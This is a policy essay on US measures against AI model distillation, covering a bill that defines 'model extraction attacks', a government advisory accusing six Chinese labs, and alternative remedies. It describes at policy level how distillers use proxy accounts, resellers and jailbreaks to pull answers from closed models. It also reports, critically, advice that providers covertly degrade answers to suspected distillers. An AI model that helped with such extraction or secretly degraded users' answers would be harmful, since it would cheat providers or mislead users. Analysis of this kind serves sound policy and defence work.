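The bill has the most exact definition. A "model extraction attack" is the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also get round access controls, use false or unauthorised credentials, or break a term that specifically prohibits using the outputs to train another model. The number of requests matters only as evidence of the distiller's intent, along with signs such as coordinated accounts or a burst of queries that fits another model's development schedule.

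The bill's title refers to theft, but a company can qualify as a model's owner through contractual rights, without copyright in the answers or a trade secret. The bill therefore avoids the hardest questions about what a distiller takes. Its opening findings are less precise, describing attackers who acquire "model weights" and "model architectures", which a distiller never sees.

Because breaking a contract is enough, each provider partly decides what the government can punish. The bill excludes any training that the owner's terms allow. If the owner rewrites those terms to ban all training, as Google's general terms did in 2024, the same conduct becomes an attack. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), critics of the bill object that terms of service are private contracts that vary between companies and change often. They want the bill to require deliberate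 account fraud combined with systematic extraction.

The penalties would apply only to foreigners. The State Department would have 180 days to assess who had carried out attacks, and would publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". A committee of officials would vote on adding later attackers to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to them. The President could also block attackers' property in the United States. On a plain reading, the required vote covers only attacks after the first assessment is complete, so it would leave out the campaigns that companies alleged in 2026, though the President could still impose sanctions over those.

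A company might appear on the public list without seeing the logs used to accuse it, because the State Department couldn't publish a provider's confidential information without the provider's permission. The critics in 何's report want a public summary of the evidence for each accusation. Publishing too much would show distillers how to avoid detection, but a summary could describe the false accounts without revealing how the provider found them.

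The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The bill wasn't law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged the federal government to pass it. Hansen defines distillation as training on another company's model through false accounts. That definition makes all distillation dishonest, although the bill's sponsors took care to protect honest distillation.

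Supporters also link the bill to export controls on chips. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, says the bill would close a loophole that lets China get around those controls by distilling American models instead of training its own. The argument has some merit, but a student model still needs chips for its training. The Commerce Department can already put companies on the Entity List without a new law, though it had not done so over distillation by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

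### The memorandum and the advisory

In the memorandum, Kratsios described campaigns in which foreign entities, mostly in China, were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaks to extract capabilities from American models, as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. He committed the government to sharing intelligence with American AI companies and exploring ways to hold the culprits accountable, The Next Web reported. A writer at Lawfare called this "governmental fist-shaking" and doubted that it would frighten Chinese labs. In *AI Distillation Attacks*, IAPS asked for specific accountability mechanisms and a policy linking distillation to access to advanced chips.

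The September advisory names six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accuse them of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, partly through "transfer stations", a grey market of services that resell access to American models. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work, and infer this from the size and sophistication of the campaigns. That inference is weak, because the number of answers a lab collects is a poor measure of how much its model gains from them.

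Some details are also hard to reconcile. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in late September 2025. They also say the data went into R1, which came out in January 2025, before most of the listed teacher models existed. The agencies may mean later versions of R1. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download. A company doesn't need a false account to train on that model's answers, and the bill wouldn't cover such training because it protects only closed models. These problems suggest that the agencies listed every American model the companies used without separating honest from dishonest use, though they don't refute the allegations about fake accounts.

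The agencies say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of all this. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction.

The advisory recommends that AI companies detect suspicious accounts, share information with other providers, and "subtly alter" the answers that suspected distillers receive. According to SecureWorld, the agencies advise companies to tell safety researchers about such changes but not suspected distillers, who could otherwise switch to another route. Altering answers is the closest thing to a penalty in the advisory, and a company would impose it on suspicion. A legitimate customer, such as a hospital that sends a million messages to be sorted, might therefore get worse answers without learning why.

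### What China accepts as wrong

China's embassy called the April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In private talks in Chengdu in July 2026, US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that some collection of American models' output could amount to intellectual property theft. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports, citing a US official, that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It said it was open to acting against actual intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

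This offer commits China to little. If the only wrong is taking intellectual property, most distillation is lawful, because a model's ordinary answers usually aren't copyrighted or secret. Beijing would find it harder to dismiss a complaint about copied hidden reasoning. China could also act against the use of false accounts without accepting the word "theft", because its competition law forbids using fraud to get data that another business lawfully holds.

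The Chinese government also has reasons to protect distillation. In January 2026, eight government agencies published a policy package on AI in manufacturing that encourages distillation, because small models are cheaper to run in factories. According to AsiaOne, the package doesn't tell companies to distil American models. The government could still punish fraud under this policy, but a government that wants more distillation has little incentive to investigate how its companies get their data. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the American measures as a new round of technology controls driven by unease about China's AI advances, especially its open-source models.

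### A start-up, a professor and a lab with false accounts

Suppose a start-up in Texas opens an account in its own name, collects 100,000 answers from a rival's closed model, and uses them to train a model that finds slow code. The rival's terms forbid this training. The memorandum and the advisory concern foreign campaigns, so neither applies. Under the bill, breaking the no-training term makes this a model extraction attack, but the start-up faces no penalty because it is American.

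The bill would treat an identical start-up in Toronto as a foreign person attacking an American model and make it an "entity of concern". Even if the start-up had used its own name and honestly misread the word "compete", it could end up on the public list and lose access to its US bank account, which is a severe penalty for a breach of contract. But a Texan company that opened 20,000 accounts under false names would face no penalty under the bill, and the provider would have to rely on fraud, contract or computer-misuse law.

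Suppose a professor asks the same model 20,000 programming questions and publishes the answers. If she only wants to study its mistakes, the bill's definition doesn't cover her, because she isn't extracting capabilities to train another model. It might cover her if she publishes the answers so that others can train small models on them. Whether she could then face sanctions depends on her nationality and the provider's terms. She could at a university in Berlin, but probably not at one in Boston. The bill doesn't define "United States person", however, which leaves some doubt about a visiting researcher from abroad. The bill also has no separate exception for research, and exempts only training that the owner permits.

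A Chinese lab could then download her dataset without querying the model. The definition seems not to cover the lab, because all three grounds concern how someone queried the model. The bill could therefore punish her for her part while leaving out the lab that used her data to improve its model. A lab that buys transcripts from a data vendor would escape for the same reason. The bill does cover foreign services that sell accounts to get around location limits, but its definition of those services excludes resellers based in the United States.

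The memorandum and the advisory do not, in principle, target the professor. But her 20,000 structured questions from a new account would look much like a distiller's, so a provider following the agencies' advice might alter the answers without telling her. This could ruin a study of the model's errors.

The third case, in which a Chinese lab uses thousands of false accounts to train a competing model, clearly fits the descriptions in all three texts. But a lab in Paris that did the same would fall outside the advisory, which is about Chinese companies. And if the teacher model belonged to a French company, an American lab could distil it without coming under any of the three texts. These rules are meant to protect American companies, and they don't establish that deceptive distillation is wrong in general.

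Scale doesn't separate the cases well either. It is unclear whether the 100,000 prompts that Google complained about would count as "industrial-scale", and even a thousand good reasoning traces can greatly improve a student model. Requiring both account fraud and systematic extraction, as the bill's critics suggest, would work better. It would spare start-ups and the professor but catch the lab wherever it was based. It would still miss buyers of transcripts, unless Congress added a rule for those who knew that the seller had used fraud.

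### Policing access

The most modest alternative is to help providers keep banned users out. Sokhansanj proposes letting labs share information about false accounts and proxy networks under a limited exemption from antitrust law, which otherwise makes competitors wary of cooperating. An existing exemption for cybersecurity information might have covered some of this sharing, but when Sokhansanj wrote in July, Congress had extended it only to 30 September 2026. A bipartisan bill would direct NIST, the US standards agency, to write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

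The case for this approach is that it targets conduct few people defend. It doesn't depend on anyone owning the model's outputs, and it doesn't affect a developer who trains on an open-weight model. Sharing information also helps providers detect a distiller that spreads its requests over five of them and may look ordinary to each.

The danger is that the same companies would decide who counts as a distiller. If providers shared the names of customers who broke no-compete clauses, and not just those who lied about their identity, a small open-weight developer could lose access to every strong closed model at once. An exemption should therefore cover only evidence of false identities and evaded bans, and leave each company to enforce its no-compete clauses on its own. Even then, tighter identity checks would make anonymous research harder and would not stop anyone from training on answers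 already in circulation.

### A new right in outputs

Congress could instead give providers a right to control training on their models' answers. The best argument for it is that contracts bind only those who sign them. A right against everyone would also bind the lab that downloads the professor's dataset, and the provider wouldn't have to prove who opened which account. It would also protect the provider's investment directly, so the provider wouldn't have to claim that the answers are secret or have a human author.

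The European Union tried something similar for databases in 1996, when it gave their makers a 15-year right based on substantial investment. The European Commission's own evaluation in 2005 found that the right had no proven effect on the production of databases. The EU's Court of Justice also held that the investment has to go into collecting existing material rather than creating data, and a chatbot's answers are newly created data.

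Such a right would hurt open-weight developers most. Model-written text is all over the public web, and a developer who scraped it would have no practical way to tell which company's model wrote each page. A large lab could buy licences or agree with its rivals not to sue, but a university group could do neither. Sokhansanj mainly objects that the labs learned from everyone else's writing and from published research, so a right to stop others from learning from them would further concentrate AI capabilities and economic power. A narrower right with exceptions for research and accidental copying would do less damage, but each exception would give distillers another way to hide where their data came from.

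### Testing for danger

Sokhansanj's third proposal is to find out how much harm distillation does before adding restrictions. CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, could study whether distillation spreads dangerous capabilities or removes safeguards. If distilled models were no more dangerous than others, the case for treating distillation as a security threat would be much weaker, and the remaining dispute would be mostly commercial.

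CAISI can't retrain Kimi K3 without Claude's answers, but with an American lab's permission, it could take an open-weight model and train one copy on the kinds of answers distillers are accused of collecting and another on human-written examples. It could then compare the two copies' skill at cyberattacks and their refusals. This would cost less than investigating a foreign company and would separate the effect of the teacher model from that of ordinary fine-tuning.

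The main objection to a careful study is that it might be finished only after the models it was meant to warn about had been released, and developers can't recall open weights. The results might also apply only to the models CAISI tested, while the leading labs release new ones every few months. These problems are a reason to act against false accounts in the meantime, since doing so doesn't depend on the study's outcome.

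Tests could also lead to rules that cover more than distillation. If a distilled model proved dangerous because it was good at finding security flaws and had weak safeguards, a model built from scratch with the same skills and safeguards would be equally dangerous. A government that took the result seriously would have to consider limits on releasing the weights of any such model. Those limits would also restrict honest open-weight developers and favour large companies that keep their models closed.
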